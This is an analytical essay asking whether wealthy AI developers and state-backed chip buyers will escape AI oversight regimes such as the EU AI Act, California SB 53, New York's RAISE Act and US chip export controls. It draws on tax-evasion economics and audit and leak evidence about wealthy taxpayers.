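# Will Wealthy and Powerful Actors Escape Oversight of AI Computing Power and Models?

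## What AI oversight regimes require, and what escaping them means

AI oversight regimes are the laws, export controls and agreements that governments use to try to learn who is building the most capable AI models and to set conditions on that work. Most are recent. California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. US licensing of advanced AI chips bound for China began earlier, in 2022.

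These rules cover a few very rich companies, and some buyers of restricted chips are backed by a state. Wealthy taxpayers and multinational companies have often escaped taxes that everyone else has to pay. AI's record is too short to show whether AI companies and chip buyers will escape oversight in the same way, but tax research has decades of evidence on how such actors respond to rules that cost them money.

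### Compute and thresholds

Compute, or computing power, can refer to the hardware itself or to the total calculation that goes into a task such as training a model. A training run's compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that all the chips together perform. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would be the car's speed.

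The totals are so large that laws state them as powers of ten. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a yardstick (they convert other chips into "H100-equivalents"), performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips working for a little over three months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth of that.

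A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Regulators like compute thresholds because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and nobody can train a leading model without a great deal of it. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can in principle check it afterwards. The expense of compute also keeps universities and small firms out of scope without a specific exemption.

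It is a rough proxy all the same. Developers can add capabilities after the main training run with far less compute, and algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms for language models contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when a legislature passed its law would take a tenth as much two and a half years later. Models as capable as those the legislature had in mind would then fall below the line, and no developer would have had to try. For this reason the article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it. (Laws also differ in which operations count towards the total.)

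### Reporting, licensing and monitoring

A reporting rule lets a company act but requires it to tell the authority, or the public, what it has done. The authority knows only what the company chooses to report, unless someone else also reports. Tax authorities rely heavily on third-party reporting, in which a bank or employer reports the same figures as the taxpayer. In AI, the third party would be a chip seller or a cloud provider.

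Under a licensing regime, an activity is unlawful until the authority permits it, so anyone who wants to do it has to apply, and the authority can refuse. But the authority cannot easily verify the application, and a licence for a data centre in one country provides little oversight if the chips end up in another.

Monitoring means that someone outside the regulated company examines the activity itself, by inspecting a site, testing a model or reading records. It relies least on the company's honesty and requires the largest skilled staff. Much depends on who picks and pays the monitor.

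Real regimes mix these. New York's requirement is better described as registration than licensing, although it forbids a large developer to build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer has to supply information and pay its share of the office's costs, but the statute sets no safety test for it to pass first.

### The regimes in December 2026

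| Regime and status | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | General-purpose model on the EU market, trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
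| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | California attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Similar publications; report incidents within 72 hours; register and disclose owners | New York attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
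| US chip export licensing; in force | Export of chips above set performance levels to China and other listed destinations | Obtain a licence before shipping | Bureau of Industry and Security; Justice Department for crimes | Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation. Civil: $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence; signed 29 September 2026 | A company's signature | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | None |

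The European regime has the strongest powers over developers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and the Commission may also designate models below that threshold. According to an August 2026 client alert from the law firm WSGR, the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw the model from the market. The office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step, so formal action may be slow. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

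The 3 percent ceiling exceeds the flat €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, the ceiling is €3 billion. The same company would face at most $1 million per violation in California, though fines for several violations could add up. A single maximum fine there is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a firm at the state's revenue threshold, and negligible for the largest firms.

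New York's law was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's statute, with a few important differences. New York requires faster incident reports than California, which allows 15 days. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) stresses that New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write further rules. California's agency has no such general authority.

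The $500 million revenue test in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts a developer together with its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. This aggregation rule stops a developer from avoiding the test by moving its revenue to a sister company. A privately held developer must also list every beneficial owner of 5 percent or more, meaning anyone who ultimately owns or controls that stake, whatever name is on the register. For publicly traded companies the threshold is 50 percent, which few shareholders of a large listed firm will reach.

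Other provisions are looser. The clause on the attorney general's penalties covers only large developers, so a company above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must file a transparency report and incident reports but faces no fine under that clause if it withholds them. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must keep the full version for five years. Incident reports sent to the state are exempt from New York's public-records law, so outsiders will see only anonymised totals, starting in 2028.

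States are only starting to set up enforcement. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's own law, SB 315, starts in 2027.

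The federal government may still override all three states' laws. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets. The order cannot itself void a state law, which takes a court or Congress. The Executive Office of the President's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes pre-emption, meaning that federal law would displace state law. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal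 government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, so all three state laws stand.

Chip export controls apply to hardware, regardless of what a model can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of nearly 16,000. The bureau's October 2023 revision set the main threshold at 4,800, and exporters need a licence to send a chip above it to a listed destination. The controls apply to the physical chip, and a separate rule of November 2026 addresses remote use of a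 chip that stays abroad. Penalties under these controls can grow with the offence, because the civil maximum can reach twice the value of the transaction.

The White House Accord has no legal force. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

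- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
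- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text says that writing the steps into law may make sense over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to the White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.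 Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an outsider had examined any of its models. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest cloud businesses, have not signed the accord.

Federal requirements were once stricter. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the resulting models and what their safety tests had found (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day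 back in office. In June 2026 he signed another order, which sets up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). None of the American regimes in the table requires a developer to tell the federal government about a training run.

### Four ways of escaping

"Escaping" oversight can mean quite different things, and only one of them is illegal.

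Evasion means breaking a rule and concealing the breach. A taxpayer evades tax by hiding interest income in a foreign account under a shell company's name. An exporter evades export controls by declaring Malaysia as the destination of servers bound for China.

Avoidance means arranging things so that a rule doesn't apply, without breaking it. A rich investor who needs cash can avoid capital gains tax by borrowing against shares instead of selling them. Similarly, a developer can stay outside SB 53 by stopping a training run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A milder form is to request lighter obligations where the rule allows it. The New York State Senate's text calls for summaries of internal-use risks every three months, or on another schedule that the developer requests and the office accepts. DWT already suggests that clients consider whether a less frequent schedule is in their interest.

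Relocation is avoidance by moving the activity somewhere with lighter rules. A multinational assigns its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and books the royalties there, and a Chinese developer that cannot import a restricted chip rents time on the same chip in a Southeast Asian data centre. Relocation is one kind of regulatory arbitrage, which also includes moves between legal categories. How well relocation works depends on what the rule covers. Moving a training run from New York to Texas does not avoid the RAISE Act if New Yorkers can still use the model, because the act also covers models that a company deploys or operates in the state.

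The remaining way to escape oversight is to get the rule itself weakened, before or after it takes effect. Wealthy American families helped finance the campaign against the federal estate tax that preceded Congress's vote in 2001 to phase it out. In AI, New York's RAISE Act at first allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* summarises the amendments that cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul's stated objection was that the original bill lacked specificity, and aligning two states' laws has obvious merits, so the cut alone doesn't prove that developers obtained it. The effect of federal pre-emption would likewise depend on what replaced the state laws. A three-year suspension with no federal replacement would plainly reduce developers' obligations, whereas a federal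 law with power to block unsafe models could increase them.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Higher fines and more inspectors deter evasion, but they don't affect a developer who lawfully stays below a threshold. Preventing that requires better-drafted rules, such as an aggregation rule or a look-through rule, which looks past intermediaries to the ultimate owner or user. Addressing relocation requires agreement between governments, or rules that apply to any product sold in a country, wherever its developer is based. Enforcement agencies have no tools to counter lobbying.

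Evasion is harder to measure than avoidance or the weakening of rules. Successful evasion is hidden, so estimates of it are uncertain and the cases that reach court are a biased sample. Avoidance often shows up in public accounts, and a weakened rule can be read in the statute book. The accord contains no rule that a company could break, so a signatory that ignored it would have broken a promise but would not have committed evasion.

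### Who counts as well resourced

Frontier developers are the obvious group. These are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models are among the most advanced. They can pay for lawyers and lobbyists, and they know far more about their own models than any regulator does. The state laws define "large" developers by revenue, which is an imperfect measure of resources. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales could afford many training runs of 10^26 FLOP. It would still lawfully escape the fuller duties in both California and New York, unless it had affiliates with enough revenue.

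Cloud and chip companies belong on the list because export law regulates them and because they are well placed to report on others, since they know who bought the chips or rented the machines. The state laws don't require them to report what they know. As DWT explains, a company that only hosts other developers' models is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, so it has no duty to disclose an unreported training run, even though it is the firm best placed to notice one. Google is a developer, a cloud provider and a chip designer, so it would have a conflict of interest in reporting on the industry.

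State-backed buyers are companies, laboratories and agencies that acquire chips with a government's money or protection, most importantly in China. Unlike a wealthy tax evader, whose government usually wants the tax paid, a Chinese buyer of smuggled chips may have a government that is content to let them in. American prosecutors can seldom reach such a buyer, so the penalties in the table fall mostly on sellers and middlemen.

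## What economic models predict about large actors

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a gamble in which the rule-breaker gains if undetected and is penalised if caught. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this idea to income tax in 1972, and most later theory on tax evasion starts from their model. Two later models have opposite implications for large actors, because in one the rich can afford to hide what they do and in the other large organisations are bad at keeping secrets.

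### Evasion as a gamble

In the 1972 model, a taxpayer knows her income, the tax authority doesn't, and she chooses how much to report. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, compares this to dividing savings between a safe asset and a risky one. Reported income is safe, because the tax on it is certain. Unreported income escapes tax entirely if the authority misses it, and bears a penalty rate above the normal tax rate if the authority finds it. Call the tax rate t, the penalty rate θ and the probability of detection p. The taxpayer will hide at least some income whenever

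t > pθ

With a 30 percent tax and a 60 percent penalty on any amount hidden, hiding $100 saves $30. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is only $6. Evasion stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches 50 percent.

This condition doesn't depend on how cautious the taxpayer is, because even a timid person gains on average from hiding a dollar or two, at almost no risk. Caution determines how much she hides. If people tolerate a given risk more easily as they get richer, which is the standard assumption, the amount hidden rises with income. It falls as the chance of detection or the penalty increases.

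Taken literally, the model predicts far too much cheating. Realistic audit rates are well below 10 percent, so nearly everyone would evade. Sandmo suggests several reasons they don't. Employers report wages directly to the tax authority in most Western countries, so the probability of detection, p, is close to 1 for most people's main income. Taxpayers may also overestimate the odds of an audit, fear the stigma of exposure, or have a conscience, which works like an extra tax on cheating.

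Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. As Sandmo points out, it assumes that every violation discovered leads to a conviction. There is little to dispute about a hidden bank account, but a developer accused of failing to reduce "systemic risks" could dispute the finding for years. The model also assumes people can cheat a little, whereas a developer either notifies the European Commission about a model or doesn't. When a breach is all or nothing, caution does affect whether a company commits it, and a company that could easily absorb the fine has less reason to be cautious.

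### Paying to stay hidden

In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) add one choice to the 1972 model to explain why ordinary American audits found so little evasion among the highest earners. The taxpayer can pay a fixed sum, perhaps for an offshore company or a complicated chain of partnerships, to lower the chance of detection.

Concealment suits the rich because the same $50,000 structure can hide $100,000 or $100 million. As income grows, the cost becomes trivial relative to income but the benefit doesn't, so concealment is profitable above some level of income.

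The proof requires only that the share of income people want to hide doesn't shrink towards zero as they get richer. It would fail if a billionaire wanted to hide the same number of dollars as a dentist, or if penalties were harsh enough to deter everyone. Guyton and colleagues consider the second case unrealistic because courts and tax authorities rarely impose very harsh penalties. Self-employed people at all income levels also hide income by dealing in cash, which is consistent with the result.

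The same logic could apply to the EU's AI Act, where fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer is violating the act, the AI Office has a 50 percent chance of finding out, and it would impose the maximum fine. The developer could cut that chance to 10 percent by spending €10 million on concealment.

| Developer | Fine if caught | Expected cost without concealment | Expected cost with concealment |
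|---|---|---|---|
| €30 billion turnover | €900 million | €450 million | €100 million |
| €400 million turnover | €15 million | €7.5 million | €11.5 million |
| €30 billion turnover, if fines were capped at €15 million | €15 million | €7.5 million | €11.5 million |

Concealment saves the large firm €350 million but would cost the small one €4 million. It breaks even at a fine of €25 million, which corresponds to a turnover of about €833 million. Even if the AI Office imposed only a tenth of the maximum fine, €90 million, concealment would cut the large firm's expected cost from €45 million to €19 million.

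Concealment can also change whether a firm complies. If compliance would cost the large firm €200 million, complying is cheaper than an unconcealed violation (€450 million) but more expensive than a concealed one (€100 million).

A fixed cap on penalties removes the reason to hide a breach, but also most of the reason to comply. The large firm could break the rule openly at an expected cost of €7.5 million, or 0.025 percent of its turnover. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the firm would pay far less for a single breach than it would spend hiding it, even if it were sure to be punished.

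More ordinary inspections may not help. Suppose they raise the chance of catching an unconcealed violation from 50 to 80 percent but miss concealed ones as often as before. The large firm already conceals its violation, so its expected cost stays at €100 million. For the small firm, the expected cost of an unconcealed violation rises to €12 million, while concealing it would cost €11.5 million, so it starts concealing too. Guyton and colleagues prove more generally that if an authority increases a type of enforcement that concealment defeats, people will conceal at least as much as before, and some will start. Specialist inspectors would do better. If they raised the chance of finding a concealed violation from 10 to 30 percent, the large firm's expected cost would rise to €280 million, and it would comply instead, for €200 million.

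The probability of detection is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor finds the problem. Tax authorities struggle with the first because they have millions of taxpayers. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could examine every one each year, so detection would depend mostly on whether the auditor finds the problem.

Guyton and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to aggressive avoidance. The fixed sum is then spent on lawyers, and the second probability is the chance of losing a legal challenge. This version probably fits AI companies better, because a developer could openly argue that certain operations don't count towards a compute threshold.

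The weakest assumption in the example is that concealment costs every firm €10 million. A company with thousands of staff has more people to keep quiet than a company with fifty.

### Secrets in large organisations

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, base their theory on that difficulty. They also ask why compliance is high when audit rates are low, and they attribute it to third-party reporting. In American data they cite, people evade 56 percent of the tax due on income about which the tax authority gets little or no outside information, and less than 5 percent where it gets a lot.

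It isn't obvious why such reporting works, since an employer and its staff could agree to report the same false wages and share the savings. If everyone could be trusted never to tell, they would report nothing at all. But a large firm can't run without accurate records, and many employees see them. Suppose each of N employees has a small probability ε of revealing the truth, because of a grudge, a conscience or a simple mistake. The chance that at least one does is

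1 − (1 − ε)^N

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance (ε) of revealing it, a secret shared by 10 people has a 1 percent chance of getting out. The chance rises to 63 percent with 1,000 people and over 99 percent with 5,000. If a firm caught evading tax must pay what it owes plus a modest 20 percent fine, evasion is unprofitable once the chance of exposure passes 83 percent. At the same ε, that happens when about 1,800 employees know the secret.

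Rewards for whistleblowers make the secret even harder to keep. If a whistleblower gets a share δ of what the authority recovers, everyone in the scheme must gain at least that share by staying silent, which is impossible with more than 1/δ people. The US tax authority pays at least 15 percent in large cases, and at that rate a scheme involving seven people would collapse. Kleven and colleagues concede that real whistleblowers may lose their jobs and fall out with coworkers, so rewards need to be substantial and the number of people involved large.

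They also report that random audits of Danish firms found much less evasion in firms with more employees. That fits their theory, but it also fits Guyton and colleagues' theory that large actors hide things that auditors miss.

The theory implies that the biggest facts about an AI laboratory are the hardest to hide. Engineers, data-centre technicians and accountants will all know about a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but perhaps only ten people will know about a worrying test result. How easily a fact can be hidden depends on how many people know it, however large the company is. Kleven and colleagues make this point about illegal corporate tax shelters, which only a few key accountants understand, and they note that a firm planning to cheat has reason to restrict information. AI laboratories also have legitimate reasons to restrict it, such as protecting trade secrets and model weights, so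 secrecy alone won't look suspicious. As laboratories hand more work to AI systems, fewer people may know about any given decision.

The theory also assumes that a whistleblower can prove the case. A genuine payroll record shows that the reported wages were false, but an internal memo complaining about a risk assessment doesn't show that the assessment broke the law unless the law specifies what the assessment had to contain.

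If an AI law paid whistleblowers 15 percent of the fine, an employee who exposed the large firm in the example above would earn €135 million. The same share of a single maximum fine in California would be $150,000, and an employee with shares in the company could easily lose more than that when the news came out. With fines that low, whistleblowing would depend mostly on protection from dismissal and the employee's own conscience.

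Chip smuggling is a harder case for the theory. Kleven and colleagues observe that large firms can subcontract work to small suppliers who keep poor records and evade tax themselves. A chip passing through a reseller with five employees raises the same problem, even if the manufacturer is scrupulous. Staff at a state-backed Chinese buyer also have little reason to report their employer to Washington.

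The two theories are compatible because the risk of evasion depends on how many people must keep it secret. A rich individual may need only a banker and a lawyer, but a large company should find evasion risky wherever many employees would know about it. Lawful avoidance involves no secret for employees to betray. I therefore expect large AI developers to rely more on avoidance than on evasion, and any evasion to occur mostly in matters that few people know about.

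### Moving out of reach

Avoidance by relocation involves a second decision-maker, because the state can respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which the two sides take turns:

1. The state decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies comply or evade. Much of what they call evasion is lawful relocation.
3. If companies evade, the state either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
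4. Companies accept the wider rule or leave the market.

A company that earns far more in a market than it would spend on compliance won't leave, so the state can credibly threaten to extend the law if it can afford to enforce it. Expecting this, the company may comply from the start. If the market is small or the rule very expensive, the company can credibly threaten to leave, and the state may prefer to tolerate some evasion. The paper's examples of withdrawal include Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

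The EU extended its rules beyond its borders without waiting for companies to leave. Its AI Act covers providers based outside the Union and requires them to appoint a representative inside it, so moving headquarters does little to help a company avoid the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that opportunities for arbitrage still remain. The American rule of November 2026 on remote use of chips abroad similarly extends US rules beyond the country's borders.

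Extending a law to foreign companies works only if they have something to lose in the country that passed it. The EU can fine a developer that sells there, but the United States has no similar leverage over a Chinese laboratory with no American assets or customers.

The game is more complicated with several states, because they compete for investment and companies can play them off against each other. The full article, *AI regulation* (2025), describes a trade-off between arbitrage, when countries tolerate differences in their rules, and fragmentation, when each insists on its own and companies have to build separate products. Clubs of like-minded countries might agree on common rules, but national interests make that difficult. Writing when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Lancieri and colleagues thought worldwide harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term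 and doubted that companies would adopt the EU's rules everywhere. New York copied most of California's statute, which is a small counterexample, although it happened within one country.

The order of moves is the game's most doubtful feature, because companies often act before the first step by lobbying over the rule. Lancieri and colleagues allow for this as regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the industry, and they cite Ireland's privacy regulator as an example. The state is also a single player in the game, which doesn't describe the United States, where the federal government is trying to override state laws. Relocation also takes time, because a developer can't move a large data centre as quickly as a multinational can reassign a patent.

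### Reputation and other motives

Fines are often a minor consideration for an AI company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds reputation to the basic calculation. A company complies when compliance costs less than the probability of punishment multiplied by the sum of the fine and the reputational loss. In an illustrative example for India's data-protection law, compliance costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion, so complying is cheaper if the chance of punishment is above 2.9 percent. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

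That conclusion holds only if the company can't influence its chance of detection. If it can, the risk to its reputation encourages concealment as well as compliance. Suppose exposure would cost the large firm in the earlier example another €600 million in lost business. Its expected cost of breaking the rule without concealment rises from €450 million to €750 million, which gives it more reason to comply. But concealment now saves it €590 million instead of €350 million, so if it does break the rule, it has more reason to hide the violation.

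The gain from a violation is also harder to estimate than a tax saving. A developer that skips a month of testing may release its model before a rival's, and if its executives believe that being first is worth tens of billions, even a €900 million fine won't deter them. Some may sincerely believe the world is safer if their company leads, and could see that as a reason to cut corners. Others do more than the law requires because they fear what their models could do. The economic models above can include a term for conscience or ambition, but nobody knows how large to make it.

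State-backed buyers resemble the taxpayer in the 1972 model of tax evasion even less. A government that wants advanced chips for its military may accept smuggling costs that no commercial buyer would pay. American penalties can raise those costs without changing that government's reasons for wanting the chips.

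## What audits and leaked records show about wealthy taxpayers

Researchers can count only the cases of tax evasion that audits, leaks or amnesties reveal. These counts would show who evades most if everyone's violations were equally likely to be discovered. But if rich people can pay to stay hidden, a smaller share of their violations will be discovered, and the worst offenders could look like the most honest taxpayers.

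Two studies, one American and one Scandinavian, tested for this by comparing ordinary audits with other records of the same kind of people.

### Random audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits some taxpayers at random to estimate how much tax people evade. Guyton and colleagues pooled these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013, which covered 105,167 people, including 12,003 in the top 1 percent by reported income. The auditor checks the whole personal tax return against the taxpayer's records and against reports from employers and banks.

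Overall, the auditors found that people had left out 4 percent of their true income. The rate was 4 to 5 percent through most of the income distribution, then dropped steeply within the top 0.1 percent, to 0.6 percent in the top 0.01 percent.

It would be odd if the richest Americans were the most honest, as these results suggest at face value, because third parties report much less of their income to the IRS. About 90 percent of the bottom 99 percent's income is wages and pensions, which employers and pension funds report. In the top 0.01 percent, about two-thirds of income comes from private businesses, capital gains and other sources on which the IRS gets limited outside information.

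The IRS's other audits, which target people it suspects, suggest that the random audits missed some unpaid tax. From 2007 to 2013, the IRS audited about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent each year and recommended an extra $967 million in tax annually. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2 percent of the tax the group owed, while the random audits implied less than 0.05 percent. Sampling error could explain the gap only if the targeted audits had caught well over half of the group's evasion.

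### What the auditors missed

Hidden foreign accounts were part of the answer. In 2008 the IRS and the Justice Department began a crackdown on them, and tens of thousands of people came forward. Most had probably evaded tax in earlier years, and some had been randomly audited during those years. Among people who first reported a foreign account between 2009 and 2011, Guyton and colleagues found 187 who had already been through a random audit. The auditors had noticed an unreported account in fewer than five of those cases.

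This is partly because auditors didn't specifically check for foreign accounts before tax year 2009. But after the check became routine, they audited 41 people who later reported accounts in tax havens for the first time, and again caught fewer than five. The samples are small, and they leave out anyone an auditor had already caught, who would have had nothing left to disclose. Even so, nearly 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent disclosed a hidden account in the crackdown, far more than the random audits would suggest.

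The other part was private business. Partnerships and S corporations are private firms that pay no corporate income tax. Instead, they calculate their profit and tell each owner what share to report on a personal return. The highest earners get almost half of their reported income from such firms. In random audits, auditors checked that the owner had copied the figure correctly, but they examined the firm's own return for fewer than 5 percent of owners, and those firms were typically small and simple.

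The IRS separately audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004 and found that they had failed to report 19.5 percent of their true profit, mostly by overstating deductions. The audits of individuals found that only 4.6 percent of partnership and S corporation income went unreported.

Even the S corporation audits found suspiciously little unreported profit among the richest owners. Among large firms, auditors found about 15 percent of profit unreported for most groups of owners, but only about 5 percent where the owner was in the top 0.1 percent. Guyton and colleagues compared these results with data on a tax scheme in which a business owner pays "insurance" premiums to an offshore company that he also owns, and deducts them as an expense. The IRS had ordered participants to identify themselves, and 12,874 S corporation owners did. Participation rose sharply with income,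 and among the very rich it was almost entirely confined to owners of large firms, the same group that had looked most compliant in the audits.

No random sample captures all of this evasion, so Guyton and colleagues estimated it under three sets of assumptions.

| Estimate | Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | Share of the top 1%'s own income that goes unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 11.4% | 2.3% |
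| With hidden evasion, low assumptions | 20.7% | 5.6% |
| With hidden evasion, benchmark | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| With hidden evasion, high assumptions | 44.2% | 14.9% |

Offshore and private-business evasion adds between 9 and 33 percentage points to the top 1 percent's share of unreported income. The range is wide because the inputs are uncertain. The low case assumes that the S corporation audits missed nothing, while the high case assumes twice as much offshore wealth and more than twice the return on it.

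These figures include honest mistakes as well as deliberate evasion, and they are based on the extra tax auditors first recommend, before any appeal. Taxpayers in the top 0.01 percent contest more than half of that recommended tax, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the bottom 90 percent, and some of those at the top presumably have a good case.

The data also predate 2014, when foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts to the IRS, so offshore evasion may be lower now. But even with no offshore evasion, the top 1 percent's unreported income would be 4.3 percent under the low assumptions, nearly double what random audits found.

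### Leaked records in Scandinavia

An auditor looks for errors in what a taxpayer has declared. A leaked customer list can expose people whose tax returns look normal, because it links them directly to the hidden money.

In 2007 Hervé Falciani, a systems engineer at HSBC's Swiss private bank, copied the records of all 30,412 of its clients. Money-laundering rules required the bank to know whose money it held, so the files named the beneficial owner even when the account belonged to a shell company. For *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman worked with the Norwegian, Swedish and Danish authorities to match 520 households on the list to official wealth records. In Denmark and Norway, 90 to 95 percent of the account holders had not declared the income from their accounts.

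Hardly anyone below the top 1 percent had an HSBC account. In the lower half of the top 1 percent, 0.07 percent of households had one. In the top 0.01 percent (households with more than $44.5 million), 0.94 percent did, about 13 times the share. On average, account holders kept about 40 percent of their wealth at the bank.

Two other sources showed the same pattern. The Panama Papers, leaked from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, listed the owners of shell companies the firm had set up. Alstadsæter and colleagues found 165 Norwegian and Swedish households in them, including 1.2 percent of the top 0.01 percent and less than 0.2 percent of every group below. They also had data on 8,233 households that had confessed to hidden wealth under the two countries' tax amnesties, including almost 14 percent of the top 0.01 percent.

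One bank's records allow a rough estimate of evasion as a whole. HSBC Switzerland managed about 2 percent of the world's offshore wealth. If about 1 percent of the richest households hid money there, and each evader used only one bank, then about 50 percent hid money somewhere. If each evader hid 40 percent of their wealth, the richest households together hid about 20 percent of theirs.

For their full estimate, Alstadsæter and colleagues took the total that Scandinavians held in tax havens from international banking statistics and divided it among wealth groups in the proportions seen in the HSBC and amnesty data. They concluded that the top 0.01 percent evaded about 25 percent of the taxes they owed.

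Random audits of 18,985 Danish taxpayers found tax evasion of less than 5 percent in every wealth group. The results could not have included offshore evasion, because an auditor who suspected a foreign account passed the case to a specialist unit, whose findings came too late to count.

Leaks can also be biased. The HSBC figure for the top 0.01 percent represents only about ten households out of roughly 1,060, although the amnesty figure represents about a hundred. HSBC's clients might also have been unusual, although they came from much the same mix of countries as those of Swiss banks in general. Because HSBC advertised in airports, its clients may have been less wealthy than those of more discreet banks. The authorities failed to match about 10 percent of the accounts with possible Scandinavian links, and some of these could belong to the most careful evaders. The Panama Papers have a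 similar gap where one shell company owns another. They also don't prove evasion, since shell companies have legal uses.

People who confess under an amnesty might not be typical evaders, so the leaked HSBC files are a useful check on the amnesty data. The top 0.01 percent owned 55 percent of the hidden wealth in the leak and 48 percent of the wealth disclosed in the amnesty data. The richest evaders therefore seem only slightly less inclined to confess than other evaders.

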